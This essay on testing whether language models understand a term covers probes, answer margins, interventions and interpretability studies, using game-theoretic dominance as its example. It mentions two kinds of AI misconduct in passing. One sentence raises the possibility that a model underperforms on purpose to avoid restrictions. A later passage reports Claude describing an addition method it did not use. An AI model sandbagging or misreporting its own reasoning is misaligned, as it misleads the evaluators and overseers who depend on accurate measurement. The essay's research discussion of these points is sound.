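Training one linear probe takes little computing, as does labelling thousands of payoff tables with the checking program. Most of the work is in the controls and interventions, though labelling would also be expensive for a word like "harm", which needs human judges.

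The behavioural test and the probe are not fully independent, because the labels for both come from people's correct use of the term. A probe direction counts as a direction for strict dominance only because it separates the tables that game theorists would call dominated from those they wouldn't. If the checking program mistakenly counts ties as losses, the behavioural test will reward the wrong answers and the probe will learn to find the wrong property. Interventions depend on correct use too, since the tester has to know which answers should change.

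After a method finds features without labels, researchers still have to look at the inputs that activate each feature and decide what to call it. Beckmann and Queloz warn that researchers can misinterpret what they find.

A probe can't settle what a disputed word means, though it might help to show how a model treats the disputed cases. The tester could train a probe on tables without ties, where every definition of dominance by a single strategy gives the same label, and then see how the probe labels tables with ties. But many boundaries would separate the training tables equally well and label the tables with ties differently, so the tester would have to repeat the fit with different tables and settings before attributing the result to the model.

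## When the model fails the test but a probe finds the distinction

Suppose a model answers YES every time someone asks whether Down is strictly dominated, while a probe with good controls separates the dominated cases from the rest almost perfectly. The model's answers suggest that it doesn't understand the term, even though the probe suggests that it has computed the correct answer. Before choosing between these interpretations, the tester should look for causes of failure unrelated to the term, many of which can be detected without access to the activations.

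### Failures that have nothing to do with the word

The simplest cause is the answer format. A scoring program that looks for YES or NO will mark a model wrong for writing "Up is always better", so the tester should read some of the failed replies before trusting the score.

The task may also require abilities that the tester didn't mean to measure. Developmental psychologists call these requirements *task demands*. A child may fail a test because she didn't understand the question or couldn't remember all its parts. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic question harder, but turning it into a story adds a demand that isn't arithmetic.

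Hu and Frank gave 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, the same problems in more and less demanding forms. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the more demanding form, the model had to write the price of the coat. In the other, the researchers only compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer, $1.50, and the tempting wrong one, $3. Across four kinds of task, the less demanding form generally gave better results. This advantage tended to shrink as models got larger, and the trend was statistically significant for three of the four. In one model they followed through training, abilities also showed up earlier in the less demanding form.

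A model may also underperform deliberately, for instance if it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

One way to reduce the demands on the model is to avoid asking it for a judgement. To test whether it distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, a researcher can calculate which of two sentences it is more likely to produce, instead of asking it which is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models generally did worse when asked directly than when their probabilities were measured. They concluded that failure on a direct question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge of language.

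That conclusion still holds, but later research doesn't support a general preference for probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods on grammar in 21 models. Probabilities did better in models with fewer than 70 billion weights, and questions in larger ones. Both methods were fairly accurate overall but often disagreed about particular sentences, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with what speakers imply, found no consistent advantage for either method.

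*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tests a difference in meaning that depends on emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and another to her friend, and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Probabilities worked better than prompts in the smaller of the 17 models, but some larger models did much better when prompted to choose between the two sentences. The highest score, 95.3%, came from Gemma 4 31B in this format. Prompting for a yes-or-no judgement of one sentence at a time generally worked worst.

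Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce this kind of emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities of both sentences less informative. When he marked the emphasis with random symbols instead of capitals or italics, accuracy fell more for the probabilities than for the choices between two sentences.

For "strictly dominated", the tester could compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Up" and "Down" after "The strictly dominated strategy is". This only makes sense if one of the rows is dominated, so it can't replace questions whose right answer is "neither". The tester could also show the model two tables and ask in which one Down is strictly dominated. If the model chooses correctly between two tables but fails on single tables, its failures are at least partly due to the form of the question.

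### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced a failure of this kind from the activations to the answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The questions came from 600 short proofs, made by applying each of 30 logical structures to 20 topics. Each correct conclusion had an incorrect version with one change, usually an added or removed negation.

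Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it got exactly half of them right. It answered YES to another 503 conclusions, all incorrect, that a program had generated. These answers alone give no evidence that it could tell good conclusions from bad ones.

The researchers then looked at the answer margin, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. It was always positive but usually higher for valid conclusions. They measured this with the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means that every valid conclusion ranks above every invalid one, and random scores would give 0.5.

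An invented example with payoff tables shows how a model can have a high AUC and still give the same answer every time:

| Is Down strictly dominated? | Answer margins on three tables |
|---|---|
| Yes | 5.0, 4.4, 3.9 |
| No | 4.1, 3.2, 2.8 |

Pairing each table in the first row with each table in the second gives nine pairs. The dominated table has the higher margin in eight of them (the exception is 3.9 against 4.1), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But every margin is above 0, so the model always answers YES and gets three of the six tables right. If the tester counted only margins above 3.5 as YES, five of the six answers would be right. The AUC would still be 0.89, because moving the cut-off doesn't change the order of the margins.

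The real figures were similar. Qwen3-0.6B's answer margin had an AUC of 0.887, and a linear probe on its activations reached 0.964. The researchers always tested the probe on a logical structure they had left out of its training. The probe's higher AUC means that the margin lacked some information about validity, but most of that information had reached the model's output.

### Moving the cut-off

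Villuri and colleagues next chose a new cut-off for the margin. (They call it a threshold, but it differs from the confidence threshold, which separates answering from abstaining.) They fitted this one number on 29 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. The fitted cut-off was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Putting the cut-off at the median margin, so that half the answers became YES, worked just as well. That method needs no labelled examples, but the tester has to know that half the conclusions are valid.

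Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, with an accuracy of 81.4%. The examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the questions used in this comparison. So the examples seem mainly to have corrected the model's bias towards answering YES, not taught it to recognise valid conclusions. When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%. That is higher than any single cut-off achieved on the original margins, so the reasoning probably did more than correct this bias.

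The explanation also held across different prompts. The researchers tested five models in 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and order of options. The further the average margin was from zero, relative to its spread, the lower the accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Part of this is unavoidable, since a model whose margins are all on one side of zero must score 50% on a balanced test. Changing the prompt also moved the accuracy much more than it moved the AUC, which is more informative.

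Larger models in the same family had less to repair:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model writes freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

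The 8B model's lower score for free writing was a format problem. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, it wrote neither YES nor NO. Of the other replies, 93.7% were right.

The probe's AUC exceeded the margin's by about 0.08 in the smallest model but by less than 0.01 in the largest, partly because both AUCs there were close to 1, which left little room for a difference. Even at 8B, the margin ranked about twice as many pairs wrongly as the probe did. Harder questions might show a larger gap.

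### What did the margin and the probe detect?

A high AUC doesn't show that the model followed the logic, because an incorrect conclusion can sound implausible by itself. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, and it did especially well on negated conclusions. When the incorrect version used the same words but swapped the roles of the things it mentioned, the probe reached only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them. So the activations carried some information about whether the conclusion followed from the premises, but the overall figure of 0.964 exaggerates how much, and the margin may too.

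The smallest-number shortcut would cause this problem in a test of "strictly dominated". On random two-by-two tables, with Down dominated in half of them, the shortcut alone would give an AUC of about 0.83. If the tester uses only tables where the smallest number is in Down's row, the shortcut's AUC falls to 0.5.

To rule out plausibility altogether, the researchers wrote a second test about an ant that moves around a grid. The model read a list of moves and had to say whether the ant ended at a given position. Each false position was the true end of another ant's path, so the position alone gave no clue. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. For paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704.

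This control shows that the method doesn't always find a hidden ability. But the results for short paths also limit the main finding. The probe was 0.204 above chance and the answer margin was only 0.087 above chance, so less than half of what the probe detected showed up in the answer margin.

### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a model whose answers are no better than chance. Each predicts a different combination of results:

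| Explanation | AUC of the answer margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-off is in the wrong place | High | High | A new cut-off, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| The model computes the distinction, but its answer doesn't depend on it | About 0.5 | High | Using the activations directly |
| There is no distinction to find | Low | Low | Nothing |

Real cases can combine these explanations. On the logic questions, Qwen3-0.6B's main problem was a misplaced cut-off, but it also lost a small part of the information before the output. On the short ant paths, it lost more of the information. The last explanation needs qualifying, because a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form. A model that hasn't computed an answer by the end of the prompt might also still do so if it can write out its reasoning.

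A misplaced cut-off doesn't explain every poor result on yes-or-no questions. Pasternak scored yes-or-no judgements in pairs, counting a pair as correct if the answer margin was higher for the better sentence. This scoring cancels out a general bias towards yes, but his results were still weak, so the margins must often have been in the wrong order.

Sometimes a model's scores rank valid and invalid conclusions almost entirely backwards. When Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model was distinguishing valid conclusions from invalid ones very well, but it attached the wrong letters to them. Accuracy stays near 50% or below with any single cut-off, but swapping the two letters would make most answers right.

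For strict dominance, a reversed ranking could have a more serious cause than confusion over the answer letters: the model may take "dominated" to mean "dominant". It would then also give higher margins to the wrong tables whenever one row dominates the other. The tester can distinguish these causes by replacing the letters with YES and NO. If the ranking is then correct, the model had confused the letters, but if it is still reversed, the model has probably misunderstood the term.

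### How much knowledge is hidden?

Earlier studies concluded that models know more than their answers show, and Villuri and colleagues argue that most of this "hidden knowledge" is already in the output logits. How well their argument applies to each study depends on what that study measured.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model's answer was right. They tested four models on ten sets of questions and found that probes worked best on the tokens containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the logits. On a set of mathematics questions, the figures were 0.92 and 0.71.

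A misplaced cut-off can't produce these differences, because the AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. A more damaging finding came when Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. They tried to predict which conclusions were right from ten visible features, such as length and whether the answer looked complete. For the 4B model under strict marking, these features gave an AUC of 0.947 on new material, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models' mistakes were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise without looking inside the model.

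The scores also depended on how the answers were labelled. If a program marks answers by looking for keywords, its labels partly reflect wording, so a probe that detects wording will seem to detect correctness. With such labels, the probe reached 0.856 and the visible features reached 0.870. Orgad and colleagues used automatic rules to mark most of their answers, so their probes might have benefited in the same way. Another reason for caution is that their probes rarely did better than the logits when trained on one kind of question and tested on another.

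But they also had the probe choose among 30 answers that the model had given to the same question. In some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. A probe that only recognised easy questions could not have done this, because all the answers were to the same question. The probe might still have used visible differences between the answers, so this experiment, too, needs a comparison with those features.

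Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer stronger evidence. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers to one question. If $A$ is the set of right answers, $B$ is the set of plausible wrong ones and $S$ gives each answer a score, then

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,b) \text{ with } S(a) > S(b)}{|A| \times |B|}, \qquad a \in A,\ b \in B.$$

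Researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two of the six possible answers were right and four were wrong, so there were eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. When the answers were ranked by their probabilities, the right answer came out higher in three pairs. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was correct and ranked the answers by the probability it gave to "correct", the right answer was higher in five. With a probe on the model's activations, it was higher in all eight.

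Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's average $K$ was 40% higher (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5) than that of the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

A misplaced cut-off can't explain this gap either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves $K$ unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues calculated the probability of "correct" from the logits of just two possible replies, so it ranks the answers in the same order as the margin between those replies. Villuri and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that most of the 40% was available in the output.

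The two replies in Gekhman and colleagues' prompt were the letters A, for correct, and B, for incorrect, and letters of this kind caused the reversal in Qwen3-4B. They can't have caused a full reversal here, since this score did better than the other two based on the output. But they may have weakened the score, and repeating the experiment with the words "correct" and "incorrect" would show whether the gap shrinks. The probe also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on 2,000 labelled questions, while the model judged the answers without any examples. A fairer comparison would put some worked examples in the prompt.

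*LUMOS* (2026) states that probe studies consistently find a gap between what models encode and what they express. That is a fair description, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what the researchers compare the probe with.

None of these experiments tested the meaning of a word. They used logical conclusions, positions on a grid, facts and other ordinary test questions, on models with at most 9 billion weights. Villuri and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the information their probe found affects the answer. Their method is easy to apply to "strictly dominated", but the results could be quite different.

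### Would a penalty have repaired the answers?

Villuri and colleagues did not try a penalty for errors. If each error lost 3 points, a model that always answers YES would lose an average of 1 point per question on a balanced set of 1,200 questions. The answer margins show that Qwen3-0.6B has some ability to recognise valid conclusions, so it would be a mistake to infer from errors under a penalty that it has none.

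Even a model that responded perfectly to the penalty would probably not have corrected its answers. Judging from the reported figures, most of Qwen3-0.6B's margins were between about 1.7 and 4.2. A penalty of 3 requires a margin of only 1.1 to answer, so the model would still answer YES nearly every time. At a penalty of about 19, which requires a margin of about 2.9, it would abstain on roughly half the questions. Most of those questions would have invalid conclusions, so its abstentions would be informative. But it would never answer NO, because both kinds of error carry the same penalty and YES therefore has the higher expected score whenever the margin favours it.

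Unequal penalties could change that. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong YES loses $L_Y$ and a wrong NO loses $L_N$. For a model that treats its margin $m$ as a measure of confidence, YES then has the higher average score when

$$m > \ln \frac{1+L_Y}{1+L_N}.$$

A loss of about 18 points for a wrong YES and none for a wrong NO would put the cut-off near 2.93, the value that gave 81% accuracy. However, small models have hardly responded to the size of a stated penalty in other experiments. The tester would also need to know the model's margins to choose these numbers, so fitting the cut-off directly is simpler. If a stated penalty did improve the answers, the change in wording might also be responsible, since a few worked examples removed the tendency to say YES.

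A training reward would have a better chance, because the model would sometimes produce NO and could learn from the reward. At a margin of 2.93, it gives NO a probability of about 5% if only the two answers are possible. The tester could find out what the training changed by comparing the AUC on new questions before and after. If accuracy rises from 50% to 81% while the AUC stays near 0.89, the training has mainly moved the cut-off. If the AUC also rises, the model has become better at telling the two cases apart, and its success is weaker evidence of what it could do before.

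### Does the model have the word?

Suppose the tester has ruled out problems with the format and the labels, and the probe still separates dominated strategies from the others, but the model answers correctly only by luck. Then there is a good case that the model doesn't understand the word. People use "strictly dominated" to tell each other which strategies to rule out, and this model's answers are useless for that. The payoffs in the prompt already determine which strategies are dominated, so it isn't enough for the model to contain that information. By Harding's conditions for representation, the model must also use it.

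On the other hand, people can know a word and fail to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues compare their results to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when someone can't recall a word but would recognise it at once. The repair also changes only a single number, which can't contain a method for comparing payoffs. If that change makes most of the answers right, nearly everything needed to produce them must already have been in the model.

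That argument is persuasive when the cut-off is in the wrong place. The phrase "never uses" is then misleading, because the model does give YES a higher probability when Down is dominated, though the difference is too small to change its answer. With the worked examples, the model gives the right answers itself, so the ability doesn't belong only to a larger system that the tester built by adding a cut-off. For strict dominance, the tester would have to check that the AUC was already high without the examples, to make sure that they hadn't taught the model the rule.

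The case that the model understands the phrase is much weaker when the probe succeeds but the margin's AUC is about 0.5. The model may have compared the payoffs without connecting the result to the phrase. The tester can check this by asking the model whether Down is ever a best reply, or by giving it the definition under an invented name. If the model answers those questions correctly but fails whenever the prompt says "strictly dominated" without defining it, the model has the concept but doesn't know the phrase for it. If the distinction doesn't affect anything the model does, and changing the activation has no effect either, there is little reason to think the model has the concept.

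Pasternak suggests that questions and probabilities may test different abilities, roughly comprehension and production, and that neither has to be the true measure of a model's knowledge of language. Similarly, Qwen3-0.6B could distinguish many valid conclusions from invalid ones, but its answers to the original prompt were worthless. A tester who found the same pattern with "strictly dominated" could say that the model partly grasps the term. The tester should still fail it as a source of answers until a new prompt, cut-off or round of training has fixed the problem on tables it hasn't seen.

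## When the model passes but its internals suggest otherwise

A model may label every payoff table in the test correctly while its activations still give the tester a reason for doubt. A probe may find no trace of strict dominance, or it may find a trace that the tester can erase without changing the answers. Researchers may also work out how the model reaches its answers and discover that it doesn't compare the payoffs column by column. These results differ greatly in how strongly they suggest that the model doesn't understand the term, and a failed probe is the weakest evidence.

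### When the probe finds nothing

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a probe's accuracy can be low either because the information is absent or because the probe is not expressive enough to find it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, state that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. That would be true of a probe that could detect information in any form, but real probes can't.

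Suppose an activation contains just two numbers. The first is 1 if Up has a higher payoff than Down against Left and −1 if it has a lower one, and the second makes the same comparison against Right. Down is strictly dominated when both numbers are 1, which a linear probe can detect by checking whether their sum is above 1. But a linear probe can't detect whether *either* row dominates the other, which is true for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two true cases average (0, 0), and so do the two false cases, so no weighted sum can separate them. On random tables with four different payoffs, a logistic regression would do about as well as guessing, although the activation contains all the information needed. Researchers had a similar problem with Othello-GPT, whose board they could read with linear probes only after relabelling the discs.

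The tester may also have probed the wrong layer or token. A model that writes out its reasoning might not compare the payoffs until it writes about them, so a probe on the last token of the prompt would miss the comparison. Too little data can also make a probe fail. If each activation has 4,000 numbers and the tester has only 500 labelled tables, a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly. It may then rely on accidental differences between those tables and fail on new ones.

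If a probe fails to find dominance, the tester can train the same kind of probe to predict something the model almost certainly represents, such as whether Down's payoff against Left is more than 50. If that probe fails too, the first failure is little evidence that the model doesn't represent dominance.

When a model answers YES or NO immediately and correctly, a probe of the final layer at the last token can fail only because the tester has too little data or an error in the code. The model's answer margin is a weighted sum of the activation there, apart from some rescaling, so that sum is already a successful probe. This no longer holds if the tester negates half of the questions, as suggested earlier, because the final layer may then contain only the answer, with the information about dominance in an earlier layer.

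### Information that the model may not use

A successful probe can also mislead, by detecting information that the network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained only on these pairs gains nothing by representing tense. Yet a probe identified the tense of new sentences from one such network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

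Much of this information came from the lists of numbers that represented individual words, which the researchers had taken from earlier training on other text. When the network started with random lists instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1%, which was still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could tell which strings contained the inserted "c", although it had nothing to do with the answer.

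Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's activations. They trained a linear probe to detect the property, erased the directions the probe used, and repeated this until new probes could no longer find the property. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
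|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

The probes did well on both part of speech and the start of phrases, but only removing part of speech harmed BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase information in earlier layers and no longer need it in the last one. The result may also depend on the task. In this experiment, BERT could see the words it was predicting, which is why its accuracy was so high. When the researchers hid those words, removing information about the start of phrases reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random removal did. So BERT may make some use of this information when it has to work out a missing word.

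The method of removal also exaggerated the importance of part of speech. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and had to erase 765 directions from activations of only 768 numbers. Erasing random directions then did more damage than erasing part of speech. A more precise method erased 45 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 71.0%, while erasing random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT seems to use part of speech, but much less than the original fall to 12.3% suggested. They did not retest phrase boundaries because the original data were not available.

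More recent work looks for the parts of a probe's direction that affect the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, then had it label statements True or False. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features, chosen here from 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how much a small change in each affected the model's answer margin. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

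Removing features that ranked highly in both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. This comparison favours the shared features, since the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the answer. When they repeated the experiment with different samples, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%. In one check of 90 changed answers, 86 went from True to False. The researchers argue that they had removed evidence of truth, but removing a general tendency to answer True could have had the same result.

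A failed intervention is no more conclusive than a failed probe. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, each at eight points in training. Probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 from the earliest point, but adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. One of the 43 was the fully trained model with 2.8 billion weights, whose own answer margin had reached an AUC of 0.968. That model must have been using some information about the right answer, even though adding the probe's direction had no clear effect on its answers. Xun presents the result as evidence that a good direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it, and doesn't claim that other methods of changing it would also fail.

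Results also differ between models. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were informative in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models trained on both text and images. Changing one direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B but no clear effect in BAGEL. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes that if a probe is accurate but interventions change few answers, the probe has picked up an accidental pattern in the dataset. Alternatively, the model might have recovered the information from elsewhere.

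Suppose a tester erases the direction for strict dominance and the model still labels tables correctly. Before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept, the tester should erase the direction at several layers and repeat the earlier check with new probes. If the answers still don't change, the tester can try erasing the quantities that a shortcut would need, such as the difference between the two rows' totals. If that changes the answers, it is much better evidence of a shortcut than the lack of change after erasing dominance.

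### Right answers from an unexpected method

Two networks can behave identically but work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. Running such a network on every position draws an image, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which images evolved with no fixed target. The researchers trained another network in the conventional way to draw exactly the same skull.

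Kumar and colleagues displayed the activity of each internal neuron as an image, and these images looked very different in the evolved network and the conventionally trained one. The evolved network came close to having one reusable component for each regularity in the picture. The conventionally trained network split related information into separate pieces and mixed them with unrelated ones. Changing the weights of the better-organised networks was far more likely to vary the picture in a meaningful way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are disorganised in the same way and that this limits how well they generalise. This is still a hypothesis, since each of the networks they compared draws only a single image.

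In Anthropic's 2025 tracing of addition, described earlier, Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the final digit. But when asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Presumably it had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but developed a different way of doing it while training on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers as points on a helix and appear to add them by a kind of rotation, like moving the hand of a clock.

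If a model says that it compared Up and Down column by column, this shows that it can describe the right method but is only weak evidence that it used that method. Conversely, an unfamiliar method can still be good, and people who add correctly can be wrong about how they do it.

Nobody seems to have traced in this detail how a model applies the meaning of a word. The closest case concerns whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Beckmann and Queloz describe research from 2025 that found a mechanism for processing the logical form of an argument, alongside others that respond to its content. The model was more likely to accept an argument with plausible premises (all apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits) than one with absurd premises (all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions). Both are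 valid, assuming in the second case that apples exist, but the absurd premises made the model less likely to answer correctly. On a test with only plausible premises, the model might have done well while making little use of the logical mechanism.

### Does the mechanism matter if the answers are right?

Someone who thinks understanding consists in correct use can accept all of these findings and deny that they matter. The two networks draw the same skull at every pixel, so no question about the picture could distinguish them. On this view, a model that gets every sum right can add, whether it carries digits or rotates points on a helix. Likewise, a model that applied "strictly dominated" correctly to every possible table would understand the term as well as anyone, and a description of its mechanism would only explain how it does so.

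The usual reply is that nobody can test every table. Freeborn thinks a network's understanding is often fractured. If so, a behavioural test may cover only the range where its parts are reliable, and analysing the mechanism can suggest where that range ends.

Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found such a limit when they analysed a very small model that adds five-digit numbers. The model was accurate on most sums but failed on rare ones, and the researchers could explain why. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example 77778 + 22222 = 100000, where carrying a 1 from the last column causes another carry in each of the four remaining columns. With random digits, the last column produces a carry 45% of the time, and each of the other four adds up to exactly 9 only 10% of the time. The probability of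 such a sum is therefore

$$0.45 \times 0.1^4 = 0.000045,$$

or about 1 in 22,000. A test of 1,000 random sums would contain none of them about 96% of the time.

A teacher who knew nothing about the model's internals might also have tested long carries, because children find them difficult. Analysing the mechanism is more useful when the model follows a rule that no person would, since the tester is then less likely to guess where it fails. The model's wrong answer is the evidence that it can't add these numbers, and both sides of the dispute can accept that evidence whatever led the tester to ask the question.

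If no such failure exists anywhere, the remaining disagreement is the philosophical one about Block's look-up machine, and more testing won't settle it. But the mechanism can still matter in practice when the model changes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data yet respond differently to an intervention. Changing the weights of the two skull networks also affects their pictures differently. Two models with perfect scores on "strictly dominated" might likewise respond differently to further training, so the tester should repeat the test whenever a developer updates the model.

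### Turning a suspicion into a test question

Suppose the original test contained only two-row tables in which one row dominates the other. The model labelled all of them correctly, but its answers changed when the tester shifted its activations along a direction that tracks the rows' totals. The tester suspects that the model calls the row with the lowest total "strictly dominated".

Let $a$ be Up's payoff minus Down's against Left, and $b$ the same difference against Right. The definition and the suspected rule are then:

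$$\text{definition: } a>0 \text{ and } b>0 \qquad\qquad \text{lowest total: } a+b>0$$

Both rules give YES whenever Up dominates Down and NO whenever Down dominates Up, which explains how the model could have passed. The rules disagree when $a+b$ is positive but $a$ or $b$ is not, as in the earlier near miss where Up pays 9 and 3 and Down pays 1 and 4. A model that uses totals should wrongly answer YES there, but so should a model that looks for the smallest number or has a general bias towards YES. This item alone therefore can't confirm that the model uses totals.

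A table with three rows makes a more specific prediction:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| **Middle** | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Top strictly dominates Middle. Bottom has the lowest total, but nothing dominates it, because it is the best reply to Left. A model that uses totals should get both rows wrong, answering NO for Middle and YES for Bottom. A bias towards YES can't explain the wrong NO, and the smallest-number shortcut would give the right answers, since the smallest number, 2, is in Middle's row.

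The model might also make these mistakes because it finds three rows confusing. To check, the tester can reduce Middle's 9 to 6. Top still dominates Middle and Bottom is still the best reply to Left, so the correct answers stay the same. But Middle's total is now 8, the lowest in the table, so the suspected rule gives the right answers too:

| Question | Correct answer in both versions | Lowest-total rule when Middle pays 9 | Lowest-total rule when Middle pays 6 |
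|---|---|---|---|
| Is Middle strictly dominated? | YES | NO | YES |
| Is Bottom strictly dominated? | NO | YES | NO |

The tester should write down these predictions, generate perhaps 50 pairs of tables with the same structure and different numbers, and ask the model the questions without showing the totals. If the model is usually wrong on the first version of each pair and right on the second, it almost certainly relies on totals. In that case, its perfect score on the original test resulted from the choice of tables, and it has not learned to apply the term.

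Questions like these are much more informative than random ones. Suppose a model that follows the definition answers 98% of them correctly, while a model that uses totals gets only 5% right, through occasional slips. One correct answer favours the definition by a factor of about 20 (0.98/0.05). In the earlier illustration, where the shortcut was right on 70% of items, equally strong evidence would require about nine correct answers.

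If the model answers the new questions correctly, the suspicion was wrong or incomplete. The model may use totals when one row is much better and compare columns when the choice is closer. The tester can test another prediction derived from this revised account. But if the tester revises the account after every correct answer and still insists that the model doesn't understand the term, no result could disprove that claim. If several serious attempts find no failure, it is more reasonable to conclude that the model can apply the term to tables of these kinds by a method the tester hasn't identified.

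### What each combination of results supports

In this table, a probe "finds" strict dominance only if it beats the control probes and the shortcut baselines on tables it wasn't trained on. The explanations for a failed test come from the discussion of misplaced cut-offs and unused information.

| Test and probe | Likeliest explanations | Next check | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
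| The model passes and the probe finds dominance | The model uses the definition, or it uses a shortcut that works on the test tables and represents dominance without relying on it | Change the activation, and write new items that the likely shortcuts get wrong | The model applies the term reliably to tables like those in the test. If the intervention changes the right answers and no others, there is also evidence that it does so by representing dominance |
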